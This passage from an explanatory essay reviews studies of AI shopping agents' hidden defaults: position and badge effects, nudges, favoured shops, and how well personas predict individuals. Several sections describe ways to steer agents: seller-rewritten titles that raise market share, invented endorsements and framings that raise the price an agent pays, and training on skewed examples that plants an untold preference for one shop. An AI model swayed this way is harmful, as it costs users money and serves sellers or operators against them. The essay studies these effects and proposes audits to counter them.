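where V is again the utility without the noise. Each product also gets a constant of its own, which absorbs its brand, picture and description. These are the main weights:

| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
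| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| "Sponsored" badge | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| Price (logarithm) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Number of reviews (logarithm) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

In a logit model, adding to a product's utility multiplies its odds of being chosen. Claude Sonnet 4's weight of 1.224 for the top row multiplies them by exp(1.224), or about 3.4. If the model chooses a product in the bottom row 10% of the time, the product's odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111. Moving the same product up one row raises its odds to 0.111 × 3.4 = 0.378 and its chance of being chosen to 0.378 / 1.378, or about 27%.

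All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. If all eight products were identical, each position should get 12.5% of the sales. Under the fitted weights, GPT-4.1 would instead give 37% to the top left corner, Claude Sonnet 4 would give 27% to the second position in the top row, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would give 20% to the third.

These weights give a willingness to pay, expressed as a percentage instead of a sum of money because price enters as a logarithm. For Claude Sonnet 4, exp(1.224 / 1.623) is about 2.13, so a place in the top row offsets a 113% higher price. The figure is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

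It would be easy to conclude that Claude Sonnet 4 pays double for anything in the top row, but the discount test contradicts this. With eight otherwise identical products and one of them 10% cheaper, the fitted weights predict that the model takes the cheaper one about one time in seven. It actually took it every time. Position apparently counts for little when the comparison is easy. It counts for more when products differ in many ways at once and no option clearly wins, which is also when the user's own taste ought to decide. (Few prices in the experiment were ever doubled, so the 113% is partly an extrapolation too.)

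The models' other default preferences look more sensible. All three models favoured lower prices, better ratings and more reviews. A 1% higher price reduced sales of a product with a small market share by roughly 1.6 to 2.2%, which Allouah and colleagues describe as broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers. People also respond to position and endorsements. But ACES did not test human shoppers, and the models differ so much from one another that most of them must also differ from people in how strongly they respond.

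### Telling the model to ignore position

In September 2025, Allouah and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by telling the models not to be influenced by where a product appears. The top-row weight fell from 1.250 to 1.039 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.076 to 0.977 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.659 to 0.420 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even with the instruction, a place in the top row nearly tripled a product's odds of being chosen by Claude. The researchers call the change statistically insignificant for Claude and GPT-4.1, but Claude's drop looks real given the standard errors they report.

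The order effect persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a text list in ranked order, so it doesn't come from how the models read a screenshot either. The odds of choosing the first product were 7.5 times those of choosing the last for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.9 times for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third product.

Telling the model something about the user worked much better. When the prompt kept the instruction about position and added the sentence "The user is price sensitive," Claude's price weight more than tripled and its top-row weight halved. The price increase that a place in the top row could offset fell from 105% without either addition to 11% with both. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 97% to 7%. The "Overall Pick" badge also lost most of its influence. Defaults affect the choice most when the prompt includes nothing about what the user wants.

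The sentence may have had too strong an effect, as the student persona did in the hotel study. With it, a rating 0.1 stars higher offset a price increase of only about 4% in Claude's choices, down from 32%.

### The default moves

A model's tendencies can change when it is updated, which makes it hard for users to allow for them. Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release during the study, and the researchers tested both on the same products. The Fitbit Versa's share of watch choices fell by 25 percentage points, and the most often chosen toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The preview version slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the official release clearly favoured the top row. A user of an assistant built on the model would have started receiving different products for the same request.

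Sellers can also change the default. In the last ACES experiment, GPT-4.1 acted for a seller. It received a screenshot of the page, the features of the seller's product and the sales of every product, then rewrote the product's title under instructions not to invent features. The researchers then reran 200 shuffled pages with only that title changed.

One of the products was a desk pad by Aothia. The old title began with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and mentioned only later that the pad was non-slip and waterproof. The new title moved those words forward and added "Large", although the old one already gave the exact size. With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, the pad's share rose by 21.8 percentage points. It rose by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and by a statistically insignificant 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

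That was one of the largest gains. Across all categories the average was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the buyer, and three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference. But sellers usually can't expect any gain from rearranging facts that the buyer already has, and a shopper who wanted a waterproof pad would have found the word in either title. (Titles are only one of the means that sellers have.)

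In a later version of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which also have successors now. They report the same general pattern: models differ in which products and positions they favour, a "Sponsored" badge lowers a product's chances, the shop's endorsement raises them, and rewriting a product's description can increase its market share. The defaults therefore persisted into at least one newer generation of models, though it is less clear whether they have weakened.

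### Baby names, invented cities and numbers

Blumer and colleagues gave models even less to go on than ACES, where models are at least asked for something that suits a person. They drew up three lists of about 200 items each: common American first names, names of fictional cities invented by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and whole numbers below 1,000. From each list they made 200 pairs, showed every pair in both orders and asked about it in 50 phrasings, such as "Which of these two names do you prefer?" That makes 20,000 questions per model for each list. They then checked 29 features, such as length, alphabetical order and the share of vowels, to see which kinds of item the models chose more often.

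The figures below are for names. Each is the share of comparisons won by the name that had more of the feature, so 50% means that the feature made no difference:

| Feature of the name | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel | 76% | 74% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| More common among babies born in 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
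| More common among babies born in 1960 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 34% | 37% |
| Softer sounds | 60% | 59% | 53% | 62% | 60% |
| Listed first | 52% | 51% | 82% | 51% | 57% |

These are smaller models, chosen partly for their low cost, and nobody has published the same test on the largest ones. Still, models from four companies made surprisingly similar choices. All of them favoured recent names over those of the 1960s, and they chose the larger of two numbers 70 to 79% of the time. When the researchers paired names that were alike in most other ways, the models chose the name that was more common in 2020 in 75 to 86% of cases.

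The study's title refers to the models' preference for soft-sounding names. (People tend to match the made-up word "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones.) But the evidence for this preference is weaker. As a check, the researchers ranked the names at random three times and computed the same percentages. One random ranking put soft-sounding names at 58%, close to the models' scores, while the percentages for names starting with a vowel and for 2020 baby names never exceeded 51%.

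Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name 82% of the time. A model that picks the same name in both orders chooses the first-listed name exactly half the time, so for the overall figure to reach 82%, the choice must have changed with the order in at least 64% of cases. The figure was still 82% at a setting that leaves very little randomness in the model's answers.

Yet the same model chose the first-listed city only 51% of the time and the first-listed number 63% of the time. GPT-5 Mini showed no real order effect for names but chose the second-listed city 61% of the time. GPT-4o had leaned towards the second hotel room and Llama 3.3 towards the first. Order effects are common, but their direction and size depend on the model and the options.

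Rewording the question also made some of the models' preferences appear or disappear. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which of two names it would "put first", it nearly always chose the alphabetically earlier one, which is a reasonable way to read the question. It is harder to explain why commands such as "Please identify your preferred option" tended to make models choose whichever item came first. Gemini 3 Flash was less sensitive to wording, and on names and numbers its choices differed between phrasings by no more than chance could produce.

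An assistant that helps with names often writes the list as well as choosing from it, and the two steps can interact. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented cities in groups that shared a theme, including four in a row based on the seasons. When it later chose, it consistently favoured cities from mythology and disfavoured those named after medieval trades. A user who sees only the final choice won't know how the model wrote the list or chose from it.

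### Is that a preference?

Blumer and colleagues use "preference" and "bias" in a statistical sense, to mean that a model chooses one kind of item more often than chance would explain. The questions ask the model what "you" prefer, but its answers don't show that it wants anything, or that it would recommend the same names to an expectant parent.

When economists infer a revealed preference, they check whether the choices are consistent, without asking what the chooser wants. The lean towards names that start with a vowel does fairly well by this standard, since it appears in both orders, across fifty phrasings and in several models. Haiku's lean towards the first-listed name does badly, because the favoured name changes when the two swap places, so it isn't a preference for either name.

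The researchers also measured consistency directly, on an earlier set of comparisons, by finding the ranking of the names that best fitted the choices and counting the choices that contradicted it. With one phrasing at a time, 10 to 28% of choices contradicted the ranking, apart from one outlier phrasing for which the choices followed alphabetical order. When the choices from all 50 phrasings were combined by majority vote for each pair, only 7% did. For numbers, asking "which one would you put first?" gave almost perfectly consistent choices, but a third of choices contradicted the ranking when the model was asked which number it would "personally fancy".

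People's choices also depend on the question, as the gamblers in Las Vegas showed, so unstable choices alone don't show that a model lacks preferences. It seems reasonable to reserve the word "preference" for leanings that persist when the options are reordered or the question is reworded, and to treat it as a summary of the model's choices. One practical difference is that a parent, unlike a model, has to live with the name they choose, even if their taste shifts with the question.

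### When does a default harm the user?

Some default is unavoidable. An agent that has to pick one of eight staplers needs some way to choose, and even choosing at random is a policy. A default is therefore a problem only if it leaves the user worse off than a choice based on things they care about.

These defaults often do no harm. If eight mousepads are identical, GPT-4.1's tendency to pick the one in the top left corner makes no difference to the user. A default towards cheap, well-reviewed products probably suits most people who have said nothing else about what they want. A default does harm when it outweighs a difference that the user would have cared about. If the lamp Ana would have liked best is in the bottom row, Claude Sonnet 4 is much less likely to buy it, for a reason she would reject if she knew of it.

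The models' preference for the top row is a bigger problem when shops sell places there to advertisers. The "Sponsored" badge slightly lowers a product's odds of being chosen, but the fitted weights imply that a sponsored product in the top row still has about three times the odds of an unsponsored one in the bottom row with Claude, and about twice the odds with GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly cancel out.

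Whether users can correct a default also matters. Someone who wants a pink stapler or a particular brand of toothpaste can say so, and in ACES the three main models almost always obeyed such requests. A parent can likewise ask for a rare name, but hardly any parent would think to ask the model not to favour names that start with a vowel. Position is the only hidden default for which such a request has been tested, and the request had little effect.

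Fixing hidden defaults is therefore mostly up to developers. Allouah and colleagues suggest that they publish a profile of each shopping agent, showing how strongly it responds to positions, badges and prices, so that people can compare agents before using one. A developer could also show the model the same products in several orders and have the agent buy the one it picks most often. This would take several times as much computation and should cancel much of the order effect, but it would not remove a preference for vowels, which is the same in every order.

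## Can sellers and sources steer the choice?

Anyone who can edit what an agent reads can try to exploit its defaults. In ACES, rewriting one desk pad's title raised its market share by more than 20 percentage points. Sellers can also add claims to a listing, shops decide which products get a badge, and the website's name may affect the choice.

Some of this influence is welcome. Suppose Ana asks for headphones, and one pair's description includes "Recommended by audio experts." If sound engineers really tested and recommended that pair, she would probably want the agent to take this into account. But she wouldn't want to pay more because one seller wrote "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and another wrote "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", since both sentences mean the same thing. An experiment that shows only that a sentence changed the agent's choice doesn't show which of these kinds of influence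 occurred.

### The price of a sentence

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how much extra an agent will pay for a product because of one sentence in its description. The researchers wrote six pairs of listings for headphones and six for coffee machines. Both products in a pair had the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. The researchers added a sentence to one description and asked the model which product it would recommend to a customer. They then raised the price of that product in steps, up to 26%, until the model recommended it only half the time. They call the extra price at that point the sentence's *price-equivalent*.

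At equal prices, GPT-4o always picked the headphones with the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." Its choices split evenly when those headphones cost 12.9% more, or about $17 on a $130 pair. Each such figure comes from 1,152 choices. Each product had the extra sentence in half of them and was listed first in half of them.

Counting choices at equal prices would have been misleading, because almost any addition can break the tie between two otherwise identical products. GPT-4o also picked the product with the sentence "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing" nearly every time, even though that sentence was worth only 2%.

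These are the price-equivalents for headphones, as a percentage of the price. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model picked the more expensive of two identical products when one cost 10% more:

| Model | "Chosen by over 10,000" | "Chosen by over 100,000" | "Recommended by audio experts" | "Only a few left in stock" | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | Picks the pricier twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
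| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 22.3 | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0 or less | 7.6 | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 9.3 | 18% |
| Nova Micro | over 110 | over 110 | 1.9 | 1.2 | over 110 | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Jev | 2.0 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The researchers tested it in September 2026 and the other models in July, when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were already old.

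A price-equivalent is a ratio, like willingness to pay, so it rises when a model becomes less sensitive to price. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time, which is much of the reason its figures are so large. At equal prices, all six text models in the table picked the expert-recommended headphones at least 75% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of them but gave the headphones up after a small price increase, so its low figure for experts doesn't show that it ignores their recommendations.

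The exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-4o's figure for the claim about 10,000 customers ranged from 10.2 to 17.7% when Buecheler and colleagues reworded the question in four ways, and from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones. The large differences between claims are more reliable. Claims about other customers or experts were often worth several percent of the price, while the claim that stock was running low was never worth more than 2%.

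### The same fact in different words

The cleanest test of unwanted influence changes only the wording and keeps the facts the same. GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for headphones described as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers than for headphones described as returned by 1 out of 10. No preference of Ana's could justify this difference, so the seller's wording alone would cost her money. Llama 3.3 and Jev paid nothing extra.

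The 22.3% figure needs careful interpretation, however. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the "keep" headphones only 72% of the time, less often than it picked a product that was running out of stock. But with this pair of sentences in the listings, price affected its choices only about a tenth as much as it did without any added sentence. Much of the damage may therefore come from the model giving less weight to price.

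Other changes of wording had no effect on GPT-4o. It paid nothing extra for "25% of shoppers" over "1 in 4 shoppers", or for a rating of 4.8 out of 5 over 9.6 out of 10. (Jev picked the headphones rated out of 5 only 21% of the time.)

Claims about experts and customers are harder to judge, because they may contain real information. GPT-4o seems to consider whether that information is relevant, as a sensible shopper would. On coffee machines, "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%, but "Recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9%.

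The expert endorsement may be relevant, but the sentence gives no evidence for it. It doesn't identify the experts, and Ana might not want to pay a fifth more on the seller's word. The claim about 10,000 customers adds even less in the study's sample prompt, since both pairs of headphones already have 4,400 ratings. The model was also told to treat every claim as part of the listing and had no way to check it. To find out whether an agent gives real endorsements more weight than invented ones, researchers would have to vary whether the claim is true and let the agent look it up.

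### Are agents easier to sway than people?

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people making the same purchases. Its system, ABxLab, changes a web page before the agent sees it. The agent had two products open in separate browser tabs and had to put one in the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and added one of ten sentences below a product's title. Such additions are often called *nudges* because they steer a choice without removing any option.

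They tested 17 models, all of which now have successors. Thirty people also made 50 choices each. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection. In the last column, the researchers had also made the two products' ratings and prices equal:

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, equal rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
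| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are strongly biased choosers. This conclusion seems too harsh for ratings and prices. An agent that knows nothing about the user has little other information to base a choice on, whereas a person can like the look of one product. The human figures are also averages over 30 people with different tastes. If one participant seeks out bestsellers and another avoids them, their average is close to zero even though the nudge affected both.

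The ten nudges ranged from discounts to sales pressure. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a large discount, and any agent should respond to it. "Available only for the next hour" is mostly pressure, since the agent is about to buy something anyway. Averaged over all the models, the most effective nudge was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review publication. Many users would want a real Wirecutter recommendation to count, but the researchers made this one up and attached it to either product. The average effect of the ten nudges therefore can't show how much of the influence was unwanted.

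The comparison with people also depends on the model. GPT-5 responded to nudges about as much as people did until the researchers removed the differences in rating and price. It then followed the nudge much more often, but doing so no longer meant accepting a worse rating or price.

A further experiment, with six of the models, came closer to separating wanted from unwanted influence by telling the agent what the user thought of expert advice. With the sentence "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts," the nudges had almost no effect. With "The user highly values recommendations from experts," the models followed the nudges almost every time and largely stopped responding to price and rating. Users who value expert opinion may therefore be the easiest to exploit, because any seller can claim that experts recommend its product.

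### When the suggestion is a bad one

An earlier study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), used a game with correct answers, so it could measure whether following a nudge improved the result. It tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old. In the game, the player chooses between baskets of prizes, knowing how many points each kind of prize is worth but not how many of each a basket holds. The player can uncover these quantities but loses 2 points for each one, so it has to decide how many to uncover before choosing.

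In one version, the game offered a default basket, the one with the most prizes overall. People ended up with that basket 51% of the time when it had no label and 88% of the time when it was the default. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took the default every time. They still earned about 180 points on average, slightly more than people did. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 143 points without the default to 180 with it.

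In another version, the game suggested a basket at the start and revealed its largest number for free. The researchers had picked the basket at random, so the suggestion was much less useful than the default. People accepted it 37% of the time, while the models did so 62% to 99% of the time. People earned 172 points and none of the models earned more than 159, although GPT-4o had matched people's score when there was no suggestion. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them games that people had played, didn't remove their tendency to follow nudges.

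The same tendency to accept suggestions helped when the default was well chosen and hurt when the suggestion was random. The effect on a shopper therefore depends heavily on who makes the suggestion and why.

### The name on the page

Sellers don't always need to add a sentence, because a model may already favour some shops and websites. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve mostly small models descriptions with equivalent content, changing only the source, and found that the models consistently favoured some sources. In one test, models chose the retailer Best Buy 51% of the time for groceries but 97% of the time for electronics, which it is known for. This looks more like knowledge about shops than a preference for a brand regardless of what it sells.

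*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real web searches, giving twelve agents 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and research papers. The models included the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers paired results that met the same requirements and showed them at the same positions on the page. All twelve models favoured Walmart, by an estimated 11 to 25 percentage points over an average shop. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half disfavoured Expedia.

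They also paired results where one met a requirement that the other didn't. Suppose Ana wants a hotel with breakfast and a pool. One site offers a hotel with both, and another offers a hotel with only a pool. When the worse match came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the agents that chose just one of them typically chose the worse match 68% of the time. The figure was 2% when the better match came from the favoured site and the worse one from the disfavoured site, and 19% when the model neither favoured nor disfavoured the sites.

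Results from a favoured site may also have clearer descriptions or some other advantage that the list of requirements misses, so that contrast doesn't prove that the site's name caused the bad choices. To test the name's effect, Song and colleagues swapped the site names on pairs of results while leaving the titles and descriptions unchanged. For shopping, a favoured name alone raised the chance of selection by 19 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. For accommodation, the increase was only 2 to 24 points, and it wasn't statistically significant for three of the twelve models.

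An experienced buyer can infer something about returns, delivery and counterfeits from a shop's name, and Ana may have had a bad experience with one of the booking sites. The swap shows that the model used the name, but not whether the user would have wanted it to. But a preference for Booking.com is hard to defend when it leads the agent to book a hotel without the breakfast she asked for.

### Supplying a reason works better than forbidding a bias

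Telling a model to be fair often fails to correct its bias. Khan and colleagues had models choose among news articles on the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Instructing the models not to favour any source did little to change their choices and sometimes strengthened the existing lean. Telling agents to ignore position led to similar problems in the ACES study.

Telling a model what the user wants is more effective. In a second case, Khan and colleagues used real Amazon offers in which several sellers stocked the same product. Without guidance, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48% of the time. When the prompt told it to focus on cost, this rose to 70%, so a user who asked for the lowest price would still have overpaid in three cases out of ten. Telling it to focus on speed raised its choice of the fastest seller from 54% to 69%.

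Song and colleagues looked for the cause of the bias towards certain shops, and part of it was missing information. When a request specified a price that the listing left out, the models sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop was usually cheap. The researchers tested this with pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a favoured shop and one from a disfavoured shop. They then added the same acceptable price to both:

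| Model | Chose the favoured shop | With the price added to both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% |

Adding the price helped every model, but Qwen and Llama 4 Maverick still chose the favoured shop about nine times out of ten, so guesses about price can explain only a small part of their preference.

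When the price wasn't available, a general statement that the source was unrelated to price had almost no effect. Telling the model that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. But this replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and the developer has to know in advance which shop the model disfavours.

Training is a more direct remedy. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, rewarding the choice that better met the request. Before training, the models chose Amazon over other marketplaces 54 to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, the share fell to between 50 and 52%. Nobody has shown that such training would also correct a large model on full web searches.

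### When the shop or the operator profits

The same training method can create a preference. In another run, the researchers invented shops and gave one of them the better product in 80% of the training pairs. Without being told to favour that shop, the models later chose it 70 to 75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. An assistant's operator could use such training to promote a business partner, or do so by accident if the partner's products dominate the training examples.

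Shops already have their own interest in which offer a customer chooses. Amazon's Buy Box algorithm picks the default seller when several sellers offer the same product. In the data that Khan and colleagues used, it heavily favoured offers that Amazon itself sold or shipped. The language models gave more weight to price and ratings, even without guidance. An independent agent might therefore protect its user from the shop's interests. It's less clear whether this would hold when the shop also runs the agent, as Amazon does with its shopping assistant Rufus.

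In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a shop and its sellers learning to exploit an agent. The shop could rank products by quality or by how much sellers paid, and sellers could rewrite their descriptions. When both learned what was profitable, the average buyer's benefit (product quality minus price) fell by 37%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by about 10%, because better sellers had larger profit margins and could spend more on their descriptions. Rewriting descriptions harmed buyers only when the shop ranked products entirely by payment.

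The simulation used a formula in place of a real language model, and the formula gives products near the top a fixed bonus. For agents in ACES, however, a clear discount could almost completely outweigh a product's position, so the 37% is a poor forecast. The finding that paid ranking can turn harmless sales talk into a problem for buyers seems more plausible, though it also depends on the formula.

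None of these experiments tested an agent whose operator earned more from one product than from another. The price-equivalent method would suit such a test. A researcher could tell the model that its operator earns a commission on one of two identical products, then raise that product's price until the choices split evenly. The price difference would show how much the operator's interest can cost the user. An operator that promises not to let payments affect its recommendations could publish the result. If the preference came from training, the researcher would instead have to compare the model with a version trained without the paying company's products.

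## Does describing the user make the model choose as that person would?

In ACES, adding "The user is price sensitive" to the prompt weakened the order effect much more than an instruction to ignore position. A fuller description, with Ana's age, job, habits and tastes, might do better. In the hotel study, though, student and business personas pushed the models to extremes. Those personas didn't describe real people, so nobody could check the bookings against a real person's choices. Other researchers have given models descriptions of thousands of real people and compared the models' answers with theirs.

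### Playing, serving and standing in

A persona can have three purposes. The model can play the person ("You are Ana. Which room do you take?") or act on the person's behalf ("Ana is your user. Book her a room."). Researchers can also write many personas and use the model's answers in place of polling a population.

A model that plays Ana should reproduce her order effects, but an assistant that serves her should not, even though the tasks are similar. Standing in for a population is a looser requirement, because no single persona has to resemble a real person as long as the totals are right. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) generated varied personas without any data on individual respondents, then weighted them so that their combined answers reproduced published survey totals. The weighted personas predicted the totals for new questions better than personas matched to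 the population's demographics did. An assistant can't learn anything about Ana from these personas, because none of them is meant to represent her.

In the studies below that involve real people, the model plays the person described or stands in for a group. None of these studies tests an assistant that serves the people described.

### A perfect average and four wrong bookings

Suppose a hotel offers four guests a harbour view for 50 euros extra. As before, the view is worth 80 euros to Ana and 20 to her brother. It is worth 100 to their friend Carla and 40 to Dev. An agent has all four figures right but attaches each of them to the wrong person:

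| Guest | Value of the view | Should the agent buy it? | Agent's estimate | Does the agent buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | yes | 40 | no |
| Her brother | 20 | no | 100 | yes |
| Carla | 100 | yes | 20 | no |
| Dev | 40 | no | 80 | yes |

The agent's average estimate of 60 euros is exactly right, and so are the spread of its estimates and the number of views it buys, but all four bookings are wrong. An agent that used the average for everyone would be right for Ana and Carla.

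*PAARS* (Mansour, Perelli and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon study of simulated shoppers, illustrates the same problem with a five-sided die. Someone who always guesses 3 and someone who guesses at random are both right about a fifth of the time, but only the random guesses reproduce the spread of the real throws. A company needs that spread to forecast total sales, but an assistant with one user needs to predict what that person will choose.

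### How well do models predict a particular person?

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, measured both kinds of fit on the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households year after year. They described 500 panel members using information from before 2023 and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 predict each person's later answers. The shortest description contained 34 background facts, such as age, household and income. Longer ones added a summary of the person's earlier answers, and then the earlier answers most relevant to the question.

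On the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer as the panel member 47.8% of the time with no information about the person and 53.1% of the time with the fullest description. The best match rate for any model was 53.6%. The group results improved much more, with the distance between the distributions of the model's answers and the panel's falling from 0.530 to 0.306, where 0 means identical. Some of that fall may have come from giving the model 500 different prompts instead of one, which would spread its answers out.

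The personas did best on questions that most people answered alike, and on questions about family, politics and religion. They did worst on questions about leisure and personality, and for people who gave unusual answers. This is discouraging for subjective choices, where tastes differ.

More information about each person might help. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built what they call digital twins by putting a person's answers to more than 500 questions into the prompt. The questions covered personality, reasoning and economic preferences, among other things. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and had the twins answer the same questions:

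| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers get. In an earlier test on other questions, people scored about 0.82 when their own answers from two occasions were compared, so even a perfect twin shouldn't be expected to reach 1.

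The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. It was higher for twins given the full set of answers (0.197) than for twins given demographic facts. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that a straight-line prediction would capture, which is only about 4% for the full set of answers and 2% for the demographic facts. Researchers have worried about this since at least 2024, when Hu and Collier published *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*.

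Other studies have found similar results. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) finds that digital twins often reproduce an experiment's overall result but contain very little information about how each respondent behaved. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that many models' answers to personality questionnaires stayed close to those of people in general, with GPT-4 a partial exception. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a model has used what it knows about the user.

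### When every persona votes for the same design

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) uses 29 tests in which people chose between versions of a design, such as an app screen, a notification or an illustration. This is closer to shopping than answering survey questions is. A different organisation had run each test on UXtweak, a research platform that all three researchers work for. The tests had 2,073 participants and 78 choices in total.

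The researchers gave the same images to GPT-4.1. In their standard set-up, they described the audience as a whole, including its mix of ages, education and personalities, and had the model answer for 20 imaginary participants at a time. They then changed one thing at a time, which makes six variants:

| Variant | Choices where the votes differed significantly from people's |
|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 44% |
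| GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4.1 | 38% |
| Less randomness (lower temperature) | 41% |
| Only the likelier words allowed (lower top-p) | 38% |
| No details about the audience | 46% |
| One described individual at a time | 91% |

The design the model chose most often was also people's favorite 53% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 65% for GPT-5.2. The difference isn't statistically significant, but 78 choices are too few to rule out a real improvement. Both models have since been replaced.

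Removing the details about the audience made almost no difference. Accurate details might still help, because some of the details removed weren't about the participants. When a test had no specified audience, the researchers filled in ages, education and personality types from general population statistics.

Describing one individual at a time worked much worse because the model's votes then varied too little. Kuric and colleagues measured the spread of votes with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and 1 when the votes are evenly divided. Real votes averaged 0.86, the standard set-up 0.93 and the individual personas 0.28. With three designs, these averages correspond roughly to vote splits of 60/25/15, 50/30/20 and 90/10/0. The model exaggerated people's disagreement when it answered for a crowd, but nearly eliminated it when it answered for individuals.

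The individual variant most resembles an assistant with one user, but the study compared only the totals, not each participant's choice with that of their own persona. A poor match between the totals doesn't necessarily mean poor individual choices, since always picking the most popular design gives a higher match rate than picking at random in the right proportions. However, the low entropy suggests that the descriptions had little influence on the choice. If so, people with less common tastes would get the wrong design every time.

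The models' explanations weren't much more personal. Some praised the visibility of a button that looked the same in every version, and none expressed dislike of all the options, as some participants' explanations did.

### Three ways to get a caricature

A model may exaggerate because it holds a *stereotype*, a mistaken idea of the group. For example, 60% of students might take the cheaper of two rooms, while the model's training has led it to expect 95%. Peng and colleagues list stereotyping among the distortions they found. Their table is consistent with stereotyping, since hundreds of personal answers made the twins barely more accurate than 14 demographic facts did.

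Variety can also disappear when the model's idea of the group is right. Suppose it correctly estimates that 60% of students would take the cheaper room. If it chooses for one student at a time and always gives the likelier answer, 100% of the simulated students take the cheaper room. This would make a simulated poll badly wrong, but the cheaper room is still the best guess for an assistant that knows only that its user is a student. To choose correctly for the other 40%, the assistant would have to learn more about them.

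A model may also treat the description of the user as an order, which may explain the student's bookings in the hotel study. Rewording the prompt should fix this literal obedience, but it may not remove a stereotype.

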